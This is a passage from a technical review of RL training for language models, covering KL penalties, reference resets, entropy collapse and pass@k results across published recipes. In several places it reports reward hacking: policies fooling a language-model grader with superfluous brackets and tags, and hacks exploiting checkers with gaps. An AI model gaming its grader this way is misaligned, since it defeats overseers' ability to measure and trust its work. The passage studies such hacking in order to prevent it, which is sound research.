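A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per episode, and less when success is rare (about 0.08 bits at a 1% success rate). Ten million episodes therefore supply at most ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to a network whose weights may fill hundreds of gigabytes. This limit doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning can do little to the prior.

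The bound is sound, but it limits only how much the trained policy can depend on the rewards. If the starting weights, prompts and random numbers are fixed, $N$ right-or-wrong results can come out in at most $2^N$ ways, so training can end in at most $2^N$ different policies. Ten results can distinguish about a thousand policies, far too few to teach a model chemistry it doesn't know. The bound doesn't limit how far any of those policies lies from the base model. A single result could determine whether training leaves the model unchanged or makes it answer "yes" to every prompt.

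In the one-in-a-million example, information and movement happen to be about equal. The hack requires a movement of 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits, and a million attempts at that success rate provide about 21 bits in total. But the weights are shared across prompts, so what the model learns from those attempts can change its answers to thousands of other prompts without any further reward. In the dynamics Sinha and colleagues describe, the policy even moves between two correct answers that the reward does not distinguish.

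Sampling noise also moves the policy. A 5,000-token answer contains many random choices, which often add up to thousands of bits. One passing grade reinforces all of them, and the one-bit bound does not guarantee that this noise will cancel over many samples.

The argument is therefore good evidence that sparse rewards cannot add a large body of new knowledge to a model. It does little to show that the old prior stays in place, because narrowing the range of answers, or choosing between motives that the base model already represents, takes little information. If the base model favors one motive over another by 99 to 1, about seven bits of consistent evidence for the second make the two equally likely.

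## What published training recipes do with the KL penalty

OpenAI used a KL penalty when it first trained language models on human preferences in 2019. Many developers dropped the penalty in 2025, after turning to tasks with checkable answers. Their published reasons are brief and address only some of the penalty's original purposes.

### The penalty in training from human feedback

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. A reward model, a second network trained to predict which of four outputs people would prefer, scored each output. The researchers subtracted the KL penalty from that score.

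"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" lists three purposes for the KL penalty. It keeps outputs varied, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In the style tasks it also defines part of the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference, so in some experiments they chose a target divergence and let $\beta$ vary. Each adjustment raised $\beta$ by up to 2% if the divergence was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if it was below. One set of runs aimed for 8 nats over a continuation of 24 tokens. This method sets a target for the total divergence, whereas most later reasoning recipes that keep the penalty fix $\beta$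 and let the divergence vary.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that human ratings were best with a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor with 0 or 2, even with pretraining data mixed into the training. Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) used a coefficient of 0.04 and also added a gradient from pretraining text to limit the alignment tax, the developers' term for lost benchmark performance. It reports that the KL penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but does not report the same for code and mathematics.

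### DeepSeek-R1's moving reference

*DeepSeek-R1* kept the penalty in outcome-based training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning, for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, with $\beta=0.001$. Every 400 steps, the developers replaced the reference policy with the current one, so the base model was the reference for less than 4% of the run. They explain that a policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability.

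If training had reached the optimum in each of the 26 rounds, the run would have acted like one with a fixed reference model and $\beta\approx0.00004$, but 400 steps are probably too few to reach the optimum.

R1 also computes the penalty differently from earlier systems. The older algorithm PPO subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token, which can discourage long answers because the deductions add up. GRPO puts the following estimate directly into the loss:

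$$k=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

Averaged over the policy's own samples, $k$ equals the KL divergence in the objective. Its gradient, however, is not the gradient of that divergence. Differentiating $k$ for a sampled token gives

$$\nabla_\theta k=\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}\right)\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta$$

Weighting the policy's samples by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ is equivalent to sampling from the reference, so the average is the gradient of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence in the opposite direction.

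In this form, the penalty is better at protecting tokens the reference model often produced than at deterring tokens it almost never produced. If training has made a token 1,000 times more probable than it was under the reference model, the penalty pushes it down with a weight of about $\beta$. If training has made a token 1,000 times less probable, the penalty pushes it up with a weight of $999\beta$ whenever the policy samples it. The penalty does nothing for a token that the policy has stopped sampling.

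The one-in-a-million hack from the theory section shows how large the effect can be. With the usual divergence and $\beta=0.1$, the hack settled at about 2%. Maximizing reward minus $\beta$ times the opposite divergence instead gives $\pi(y)=\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. All the unrewarded answers together then keep a probability of about $\beta$, so a hack that depends on a single token rises to about 90%. (This ignores GRPO's rescaling of rewards.)

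### The case for removing it

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, removed the KL penalty. It describes the penalty as unnecessary because "the model distribution can diverge significantly from the initial model" during long-reasoning training. Its recipe raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's method on the same model.

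This reason is weak. If a policy moves far from the initial model without a penalty, then a penalty would have an effect, but the movement is not necessarily harmless. Justifying the penalty's removal would require evidence that better reasoning needs this distance and that the policy loses little of value along the way. *DAPO* does not provide this evidence. Its breakdown of the improvement from 30% to 50% lists five changes, and removing the penalty is not one of them. The experiments cover only mathematics, so they could not detect losses elsewhere.

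Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a better argument for removing the penalty. They introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by answer length or by the standard deviation of rewards, and set $\beta=0$ throughout. They say that in training from human feedback, the penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. A rule-based checker doesn't need this, because it can compare a final answer with the known solution however unusual the preceding text is. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs.

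That argument addresses only one of the three purposes Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty. *DAPO* changes the clipping range to preserve variety instead. A correctness reward does not keep text coherent, because a checker that scores only the final answer ignores the rest of the text, as did the judges who rated only style. The argument also assumes that the checker is right, which is more plausible for integer answers to competition problems than for a software test suite with gaps.

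### Runs with and without the penalty

How much the KL penalty helps depends heavily on the grader. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In one condition a rule checked the answer, and in the other a small language model saw the correct answer and scored the response from 1 to 5. They also tested gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients and does not use a reference policy. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

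| Grader | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a rule graded the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one's, which supports Liu and colleagues' argument. When a language model graded them, the larger model's score fell to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. Without regularization, the policies learned to fool the judge by adding superfluous brackets and tags. Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every comparison, so it is possible to keep a policy from exploiting a bad grader without tying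 it to the base model.

A reliable rule does not always make the penalty unnecessary. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models on questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or how far apart two objects are. Training collapsed easily with $\beta=0$, but $\beta=0.0001$ was enough to prevent this. Their evidence is two curves of the format reward, which a model earns by arranging its answer as instructed. They suggest that the result may be specific to this kind of task. The gradient above offers one possible reason why such a small weight could matter. When the policy samples a token that it has made 10,000 times less probable than the reference did, the penalty pushes that token's probability up with a weight of about 1, comparable to an ordinary advantage.

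Training can collapse without a KL penalty for reasons unrelated to the pretrained prior. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO also collapsed at $\beta=0$ in networks trained from scratch, with a sparse reward at the end of each episode. Penalizing divergence from the recent policy that generated the data stabilized training, because it kept the policy from moving too far while the algorithm reused the same batch. Liao and colleagues' models might have needed a penalty toward the base model, or only something to slow the updates.

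*APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether training erodes the prior, because it also measured performance outside the training tasks. The study trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, another vision-language model, on visual mathematics and related problems. Without the KL penalty, the model learned faster and, for most of the run, scored higher on MathVista, a visual mathematics benchmark. Its score later fell, while the penalized model's kept rising. The penalized model was consistently better on general benchmarks, and its scores fluctuated less.

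Hong and colleagues attribute both differences to forgetting. That fits the gap on general benchmarks, but the late decline on MathVista could also have come from overfitting to the training problems, or from the instability that *Target Policy Optimization* found in models without a pretrained prior.

Some researchers vary the KL penalty instead of fixing or removing it. Hong and colleagues weaken it for correct answers to hard questions. If a share $d$ of the sampled answers to a question is wrong, they multiply the penalty coefficient $\beta$ for each correct answer by $1-e^{e(d-1)}$, which is 0.74 when half the answers are wrong and 0.24 when 90% are. Their model gained 8.4 points over its starting point on MathVista and 7.2 on MMStar, a general benchmark, but the method also penalized long wrong answers more heavily, so the weaker KL penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

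*FG-ExPO* (Lin, Gong and colleagues, 2026) scales the KL coefficient $\beta$ with the accuracy of the whole batch and always keeps $\beta$ above zero. Together with a new way of choosing problems, this raised pass@32 on the 2025 AIME from 63.3% to 76.7%, or four more problems out of 30.

Both schemes relax the penalty where the model seldom succeeds. That is reasonable with a reliable mathematics checker, but it may be risky with a checker that has gaps, because a rewarded answer is more likely to be a hack when correct solutions are rare.

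### Resetting the reference

Nvidia's *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues against removing the penalty. The case for removal, it says, often concerns base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Nvidia started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to reason at length by imitating R1. In an ablation, a penalty with $\beta=0.0001$ reduced entropy collapse compared with no penalty. But a fixed reference caused trouble as training continued, so the researchers reset it, as follows:

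1. They froze a copy of the starting model as the reference and trained with the penalty.
2. As the policy moved away, the penalty could grow until it dominated the loss and the updates became small.
3. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied a recent version of the policy into the reference. This brought the measured divergence back to about zero. They also cleared the optimizer's stored averages of past gradients.
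4. They resumed training, with a penalty only on movement away from the new reference, and repeated the procedure when progress stalled again.

The whole recipe took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight runs, using about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Near the end of the first run, validation scores began to fall. When Nvidia extended that run without a reset, performance on programming problems dropped sharply. The second run, which followed a reset and used the same settings, kept improving.

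Nvidia also added the instruction-following data in the third run, which ended when the model began repeating its answers without stopping. In the fourth and fifth runs, it penalized answers that failed to end properly. For the sixth and seventh, it doubled the number of answers per problem and made two more resets, and in the eighth it doubled the length limit.

The change from the first run to the second is therefore the clearest evidence in this recipe that resetting the reference helps. But Nvidia reset the optimizer at the same time, so either reset could have restored progress.

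Ackermann and colleagues tested resets separately, on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained the policy against a less accurate one. Resets at regular intervals raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written reference from 62% to 78% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54% to 70% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Resets made no real difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B (82.5% without and 82.0% with).

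They then asked whether a weaker penalty would have the same effect as the resets, as it should in theory if each round reaches its optimum. But in their Pythia experiments, no fixed $\beta$ matched the resets. They conclude that resets change the path of training. After each reset, the gradient is briefly large and the reward climbs. If training continues after the reward levels off, the policy settles where small changes to its weights hardly affect the reward, and the reward model is more accurate there.

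The comparison used constant penalty weights, so it does not show whether a penalty that decays during the run would work as well. The benefit of resets also did not fully carry over to a second task, general instruction following with a learned reward model. On that task, resets did about as well as an ordinary penalty at 1.5 billion parameters but worse at 3 billion, where the policy's answers beat the reference answers 49% of the time with resets and 53% without.

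After a reset, the KL penalty no longer measures divergence from the original reference model. Suppose the base model writes two correct solutions equally often, and the first round of training shifts them to 90% and 10%. After a reset, the 90–10 split has a divergence of zero, while returning to the base model's even split would incur a penalty on 0.51 nats, so the penalty now discourages recovering what the first round lost. Measured divergence also restarts from zero at each reset, so it can look small on a chart while the total distance from the base model keeps growing. In Nvidia's case, supervised fine-tuning had already changed even the first reference model.

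### The recipes side by side

The table shows that published recipes handle the KL penalty in varied ways. The entries for Z.ai's GLM-4.5, Olmo and Moonshot AI's Kimi come from Ackermann and colleagues' account of those teams' 2025 reports.

| Recipe | Year | KL penalty | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen Technical Report* | 2023 | β = 0.04, plus a pretraining gradient | A separate reference model |
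| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | 2025 | β = 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | 2025 | Removed | None |
| Liu and colleagues (Dr. GRPO) | 2025 | Removed | None |
| *Scaling Up RL* (Nemotron) | 2025 | β = 0.0001 | Reset when progress stalled |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | Removed | None |
| Olmo | 2025 | Removed | None |
| Kimi | 2025 | Kept for stability | Not specified |

Developers' choices about the KL penalty are poor evidence of what happened to the prior. Liu and colleagues trained their main model without a penalty, but only for 27 hours on eight GPUs. That model may well have stayed closer to its base model than R1-Zero did after 10,400 steps with a penalty and a repeatedly updated reference model. The values of $\beta$ are also not directly comparable across implementations.

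### What limits drift without a penalty

Clipping restrains how much a token's probability changes in each batch, but the limit resets with the next batch. *DAPO*'s upper limit is a factor of 1.28, which would let a token's probability rise from 1% to nearly 100% in 19 batches. The first reinforcement learning stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, used $\varepsilon=10$. That allows a factor of 11, so the same rise could take two batches.

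Small learning rates slow the drift. *DAPO* used $10^{-6}$, *Scaling Up RL* $2\times10^{-6}$ and *DeepSeek-R1* $3\times10^{-6}$. The first two used the optimizer AdamW, which typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each update. Ten thousand updates at *DAPO*'s rate could therefore move a weight by roughly 0.01 if they all pushed in the same direction. Some smaller studies, including Liao and colleagues', also train only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that limits how an update can change the model.

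On-policy data keeps early updates close to the base model, but this effect weakens as the policy's own text changes. Large runs also use some off-policy data. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the time it trained on the last batch, the policy that had generated those answers was 15 updates old.

Mixed objectives can pull the policy back toward ordinary text. The 2023 Qwen recipe used a pretraining gradient, which continued training on the kind of data that had formed the prior. R1's developers used more targeted measures. They added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, they also fine-tuned the model on a mixture of reasoning and other material, including writing. Comparing the released R1 with its base model therefore measures the combined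 effect of reinforcement learning and a partial repair.

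## Entropy collapse measured during training

Developers who train without a KL penalty can still track how much the policy narrows by measuring the entropy of its next-token choices, which they can calculate from the probabilities already computed for each update. In many published runs, this entropy falls close to zero, with most of the drop in the first few hundred steps. Researchers disagree about what the model loses as a result.

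### The feedback loop

Whether reinforcing a token lowers or raises entropy depends on how likely the token already was. Suppose a model solving an algebra problem will next write "factor" with probability 90% or "substitute" with probability 10%. The entropy of that choice is 0.33 nats. The network computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. If an update reinforces the likely token by raising the logit of "factor" by 0.5, its probability rises to 94% and the entropy falls to 0.24 nats. If the update instead raises the logit of the rarer token, "substitute", by 0.5, the probability of "factor" drops to 85% and the entropy rises to 0.43 nats.

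Now suppose that "factor" also leads to the right answer slightly more often. Training makes "factor" more likely, so the next batch contains fewer attempts at substitution. Substitution cannot earn reward in a group of answers that never uses it. With groups of eight, this happens 43% of the time when "factor" has a probability of 90%, and about 60% of the time when it has a probability of 94%.

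Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, put this into a formula. They consider an idealized policy with a separate logit for every token in every context. One small training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the entropy by

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

where $A(a)$ is the advantage of token $a$. If the tokens that the policy already favours tend to have high advantages, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B, they found that it stayed positive throughout. It was largest on easy prompts, where the model's confidence was a good guide to correctness, and smaller on hard ones. So the collapse starts from something the pretrained prior gets right.

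*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) traces most of the fall in entropy to tokens with positive advantages. When an answer scores well, the update raises the probability of each sampled token and lowers that of every alternative at that position. When an answer scores badly, it does the reverse. Since the policy mostly samples likely tokens, updates from good answers tend to concentrate probability, while those from bad answers spread it out. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only one kind of token at a time. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats with only positive-advantage tokens, 0.88 with only negative-advantage tokens, and 0.018 with ordinary GRPO, which uses both.

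A few rare tokens also have a large effect on entropy. At the first training step, Cui and colleagues multiplied each token's deviation from the average log probability by its deviation from the average advantage. The mean over all tokens was 0.003, but the top 0.02% averaged 5.65. With eight answers per prompt, an advantage cannot exceed about 2.65, and a token's log probability can exceed the average by no more than the average entropy, which was 0.37 nats for the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training. The product for a likely token in a good answer is therefore at most about 1, so the extreme values must come mainly from rare tokens in wrong answers, which the update makes rarer still.

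Entropy would fall somewhat even if the reward favoured no answer over another. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) analyse training in which every answer earns a reward of 1 and the algorithm does not subtract the average reward. Suppose two tokens start at 50% each, and random sampling moves them to 60–40 in one direction or the other. On average, neither token gains probability, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. Their theorem requires entropy to be concave along each update, as it is in this example. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, reduces this sampling noise, and it slowed the loss of entropy in their experiments.

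The covariance formula predicts the direction of entropy change better than its size. Cui and colleagues treated each whole answer as one action and found that the covariance and the fall in entropy followed similar curves. Jin and colleagues compared the covariance with the entropy change at each step in five training set-ups and found only weak correlations. They suspect the optimizer is the cause, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while real runs use AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight.

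### A fitted curve and its ceiling

Cui and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 11 base models on mathematics and programming, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, on average 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

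They found that validation accuracy $R$ followed entropy $H$ closely along the curve

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

with two coefficients fitted for each model and dataset. When entropy runs out, $H=0$ and accuracy reaches a ceiling of $b-a$. With $a=0.4$ and $b=0.9$, for example, accuracy would be 24% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 46% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. The last tenth of a nat would buy four points, and then there would be nothing left to spend.

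Using a fit to only the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues forecast the next 200 steps for the Qwen2.5 models with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The fit's coefficients stayed about the same when the reinforcement learning algorithm changed, but not when the training data did. They also varied smoothly with model size.

That is good evidence that runs of this kind follow a regular path. It is weaker evidence for the particular equation, since the exponential in the example above stays within two points of a straight line. It also does not show that losing entropy causes the gain, or that the ceiling would remain if someone intervened. Cui and colleagues note that other studies, with different starting models or with off-policy data, saw different entropy patterns. They attribute the ceiling to the entropy collapse, not to an intrinsic limit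 of reinforcement learning.

### Whether accuracy has to cost entropy

Huang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for much of the relation. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $\rho$, the entropy of its whole answers splits into

$$H=h(\rho)+\rho H^{+}+(1-\rho)H^{-}$$

Here $H^{+}$ is the entropy among correct answers, $H^{-}$ is the entropy among wrong ones, and $h(\rho)$ is the uncertainty about which kind will come up, at most 0.69 nats. In their experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Take 150 nats and 50 nats. If accuracy rises from 20% to 80% while both groups stay exactly as varied as they were, total entropy falls from about 130 nats to 70. Nearly half the entropy disappears without the loss of a single correct solution, and it falls almost linearly with accuracy. (Cui and colleagues averaged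 over tokens, so the correspondence with their curve is rough.)

This accounts for some of the fall in entropy, but Huang and colleagues do not think it accounts for all. It also cannot explain why other studies find less variety among correct answers when they sample repeatedly.

Jin and colleagues directly tested whether accuracy still improves when entropy is maintained. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition problems with an entropy bonus that switched on only when entropy dropped below 0.37 nats, its value before training. The bonus grew while entropy stayed below this threshold and shrank once it recovered. Entropy dipped sharply, climbed back and then fluctuated around the threshold. The model reached 34.0% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 31.4% for the same training without the bonus. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, it scored 45.4% with the bonus and 45.0%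 without it, although the final entropies differed by a factor of 17.

The result is consistent with the fitted curve, which describes training without such interventions, but it counts against the interpretation that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. However, the model did worse with the bonus on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that the training data did not cover, scoring 6.3% compared with 12.4% without it.

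The correlation between entropy and accuracy also depends on the task. Across Jin and colleagues' runs, it was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, between −0.15 and 0.42 on the five mathematics benchmarks, and +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following. When they repeated the analysis with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation on IF-Eval changed sign, to −0.83.

Some of the benefit of low entropy may come from the test setup. Every answer was sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature would sharpen the distribution, so a policy with more entropy might close part of the gap on LiveCodeBench without further training.

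Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's token probabilities a weaker signal of whether its answers were correct, a form of erosion that accuracy scores don't measure. Before training, the model generally gave its correct answers higher average token probabilities than its wrong ones. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. The effect was stronger when they deliberately pushed entropy down and weaker when they held it up. Training also narrowed the gap in Llama. A narrower range of outputs doesn't by itself imply this erosion, since a model could become more certain only where its answers are correct.

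### Raising the upper clipping limit

Clipping, which is meant to keep updates small, can speed up entropy collapse. *DAPO* explains why with two tokens from a rewarded answer. With the usual clipping limit of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops. For a token at 0.9, the cutoff would be 1.08, above the maximum probability of 1, so the limit never constrains it. Clipping therefore holds back the rare token, whose increase would have widened the distribution. In *DAPO*'s runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

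*DAPO* introduces Clip-Higher, which raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. The difference compounds, so a climb to nearly 100% can take seven fewer batches. *DAPO* keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because widening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero.

With the change, entropy stayed well above its previous level during training. The 2024 AIME score rose from 36% to 38% when the change was added to the recipe, a modest part of the recipe's total gain. Two points is less than one problem on a 30-problem test, although the scores are averages over 32 attempts.

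*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the rule in its title, and Jin and colleagues' experiments are consistent with it. Widening only the lower limit from 0.2 to 0.28 reduced the final entropy slightly, from 0.018 to 0.016 nats, while tightening that limit to 0.12 raised the entropy to 0.047. Removing clipping raised it to 0.067.

Clipping has no effect if the algorithm updates the policy only once per batch, because the policy is then identical to the one that generated the answers and every probability ratio is 1. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the model's final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two, and 0.018 with four. Reusing data therefore caused much of the entropy collapse in those runs.

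### Other remedies

The most obvious remedy for entropy collapse is to add an entropy bonus to the objective, as older reinforcement learning algorithms do. Cui and colleagues found the bonus hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy over the other settings. A KL penalty toward the starting model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature during training only delays the collapse, according to *STARE* (2026).

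Cui and colleagues targeted the few tokens with extreme covariances. Their Clip-Cov method randomly selects some of these tokens, about 2 in every 10,000 overall, and excludes them from the update. KL-Cov instead penalizes divergence from the policy that generated the batch on the tokens with the highest covariances. On seven mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-32B averaged 45.8% with plain GRPO, 47.2% with Clip-Higher, 50.3% with Clip-Cov and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The 7B model's averages ranged only from 38.6% to 40.6%. Clip-Higher helped early on but later became unstable.

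Jin and colleagues did not reproduce those gains. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with four updates per batch. Before training, the model averaged 20.4% on the mathematics benchmarks and 13.2% on the two tests outside mathematics.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 21.1% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 18.6% |
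| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 19.5% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 19.2% |
| Bonus below 0.37 nats | 0.309 | 45.4% | 18.0% |
| Entropy term in the advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 20.5% |
| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7% | 19.4% |
| Only negative advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% | 18.7% |
| Only positive advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% | 19.6% |

Final entropy varies by a factor of 60, but the mathematics scores differ by at most 3.4 points. Jin and colleagues' own method, which lowers the weight of positive advantages whenever entropy drops below 0.2 nats, scores highest, but only 0.7 points above plain GRPO. The scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the 2025 AIME and the entropies from the end of training, so the two columns may come from somewhat different models.

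These results may differ from Cui and colleagues' because their larger gains came from a 32B model, they allowed answers twice as long, and they tested at lower temperatures, which favour a policy that has kept more entropy. It is too early to conclude that preserving entropy never helps, but a small model trained on short answers evidently gains little from it.

*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposes adding a token's entropy to its advantage to encourage choices made under uncertainty. The method failed at this stated purpose in Jin and colleagues' test, where it left entropy slightly lower than plain GRPO did. This is probably because the added term passes no gradient through the entropy itself. It acts as extra reward for whichever token the policy sampled, which makes that token more probable. The method still had the second-highest mathematics score in the table.

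More varied training data helps keep entropy up. With one update per batch, Jin and colleagues' model finished with an entropy of 0.118 nats when trained on the full dataset and 0.024 nats when trained on 616 problems from a few clusters of similar problems. Its average mathematics score was about a point higher after training on the smaller set.

*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents for long research tasks, counts a fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. The developers then return to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resume with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. They don't use a strong bonus from the start because it can interfere with learning from early successes. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes successive attempts to stabilize entropy in a small search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded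 in the next two. Clip-Higher alone did not stabilize it in the fourth. In the fifth, with Clip-Cov, entropy still oscillated, but by decreasing amounts.

Huang and colleagues propose a conditional KL penalty that compares the policy's distribution over correct answers with the reference model's and leaves wrong answers unconstrained. Making every correct answer twice as likely incurs no penalty, but replacing several correct solutions with one does. In training runs of up to 20 passes through a mathematics dataset, this method preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary KL penalty, with higher accuracy.

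### Reading an entropy curve

Researchers usually measure entropy on the prompts they train on, where narrowing should be greatest. Jin and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty about the text of the prompts, which the model is not rewarded for predicting. This uncertainty fell on AIME problems and, by less, on the unrelated instructions of IF-Eval. Some narrowing therefore spreads beyond the training domain, but entropy measured on training prompts probably overstates how much narrowing occurs there.

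Average entropy also doesn't distinguish uncertainty about phrasing from uncertainty about method. *Reasoning with Exploration* finds that words which direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", have higher entropy than other words. A policy could become more certain about phrasing while still varying its method, or the reverse, and the average could fall by the same amount. Jin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the variety of word sequences in a model's answers, but ten differently worded copies of one proof would also score high for variety.

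High entropy can be a bad sign. *DAPO* describes runs in which the loss gave too little weight to each token of a very long answer. As a result, training failed to suppress gibberish and repetition, and entropy rose along with answer length. When Jin and colleagues trained Llama only on negative advantages, entropy reached 2.18 nats and the average mathematics score was 17%, compared with 21% for plain GRPO.

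Entropy is calculated from the policy alone, without comparing it to the base model. A policy can end training with the same entropy it started with after moving all its probability to text the base model would almost never write, so a flat entropy curve is not evidence that the prior has survived. A falling curve shows only that the range of outputs has narrowed. Pass@k at large k is a better test of whether that narrowing has removed correct solutions.

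## Repeated sampling and the range of problems solved

To test whether training has removed correct solutions, researchers give a base model and its trained version the same problems and the same large number of attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models solve more problems when each model gets one attempt per problem, but base models solve more when each gets hundreds. Soon afterwards, researchers at Nvidia reported that long training had widened the range of problems a model could solve on some tasks.

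### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that others had trained with GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. The training rewarded only correct answers. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. The researchers drew 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the 2024 AIME. The base models overtook the trained ones once $k$, the number of answers allowed per problem, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and visual mathematics.

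They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves to see how the gap develops. They trained it on 2,000 problems from the competition collection Omni-MATH, with no KL penalty, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training step | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
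| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Early training raised pass@1 with little loss in pass@256. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on held-out problems rose by 14.9 points and pass@256 fell by 0.8. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

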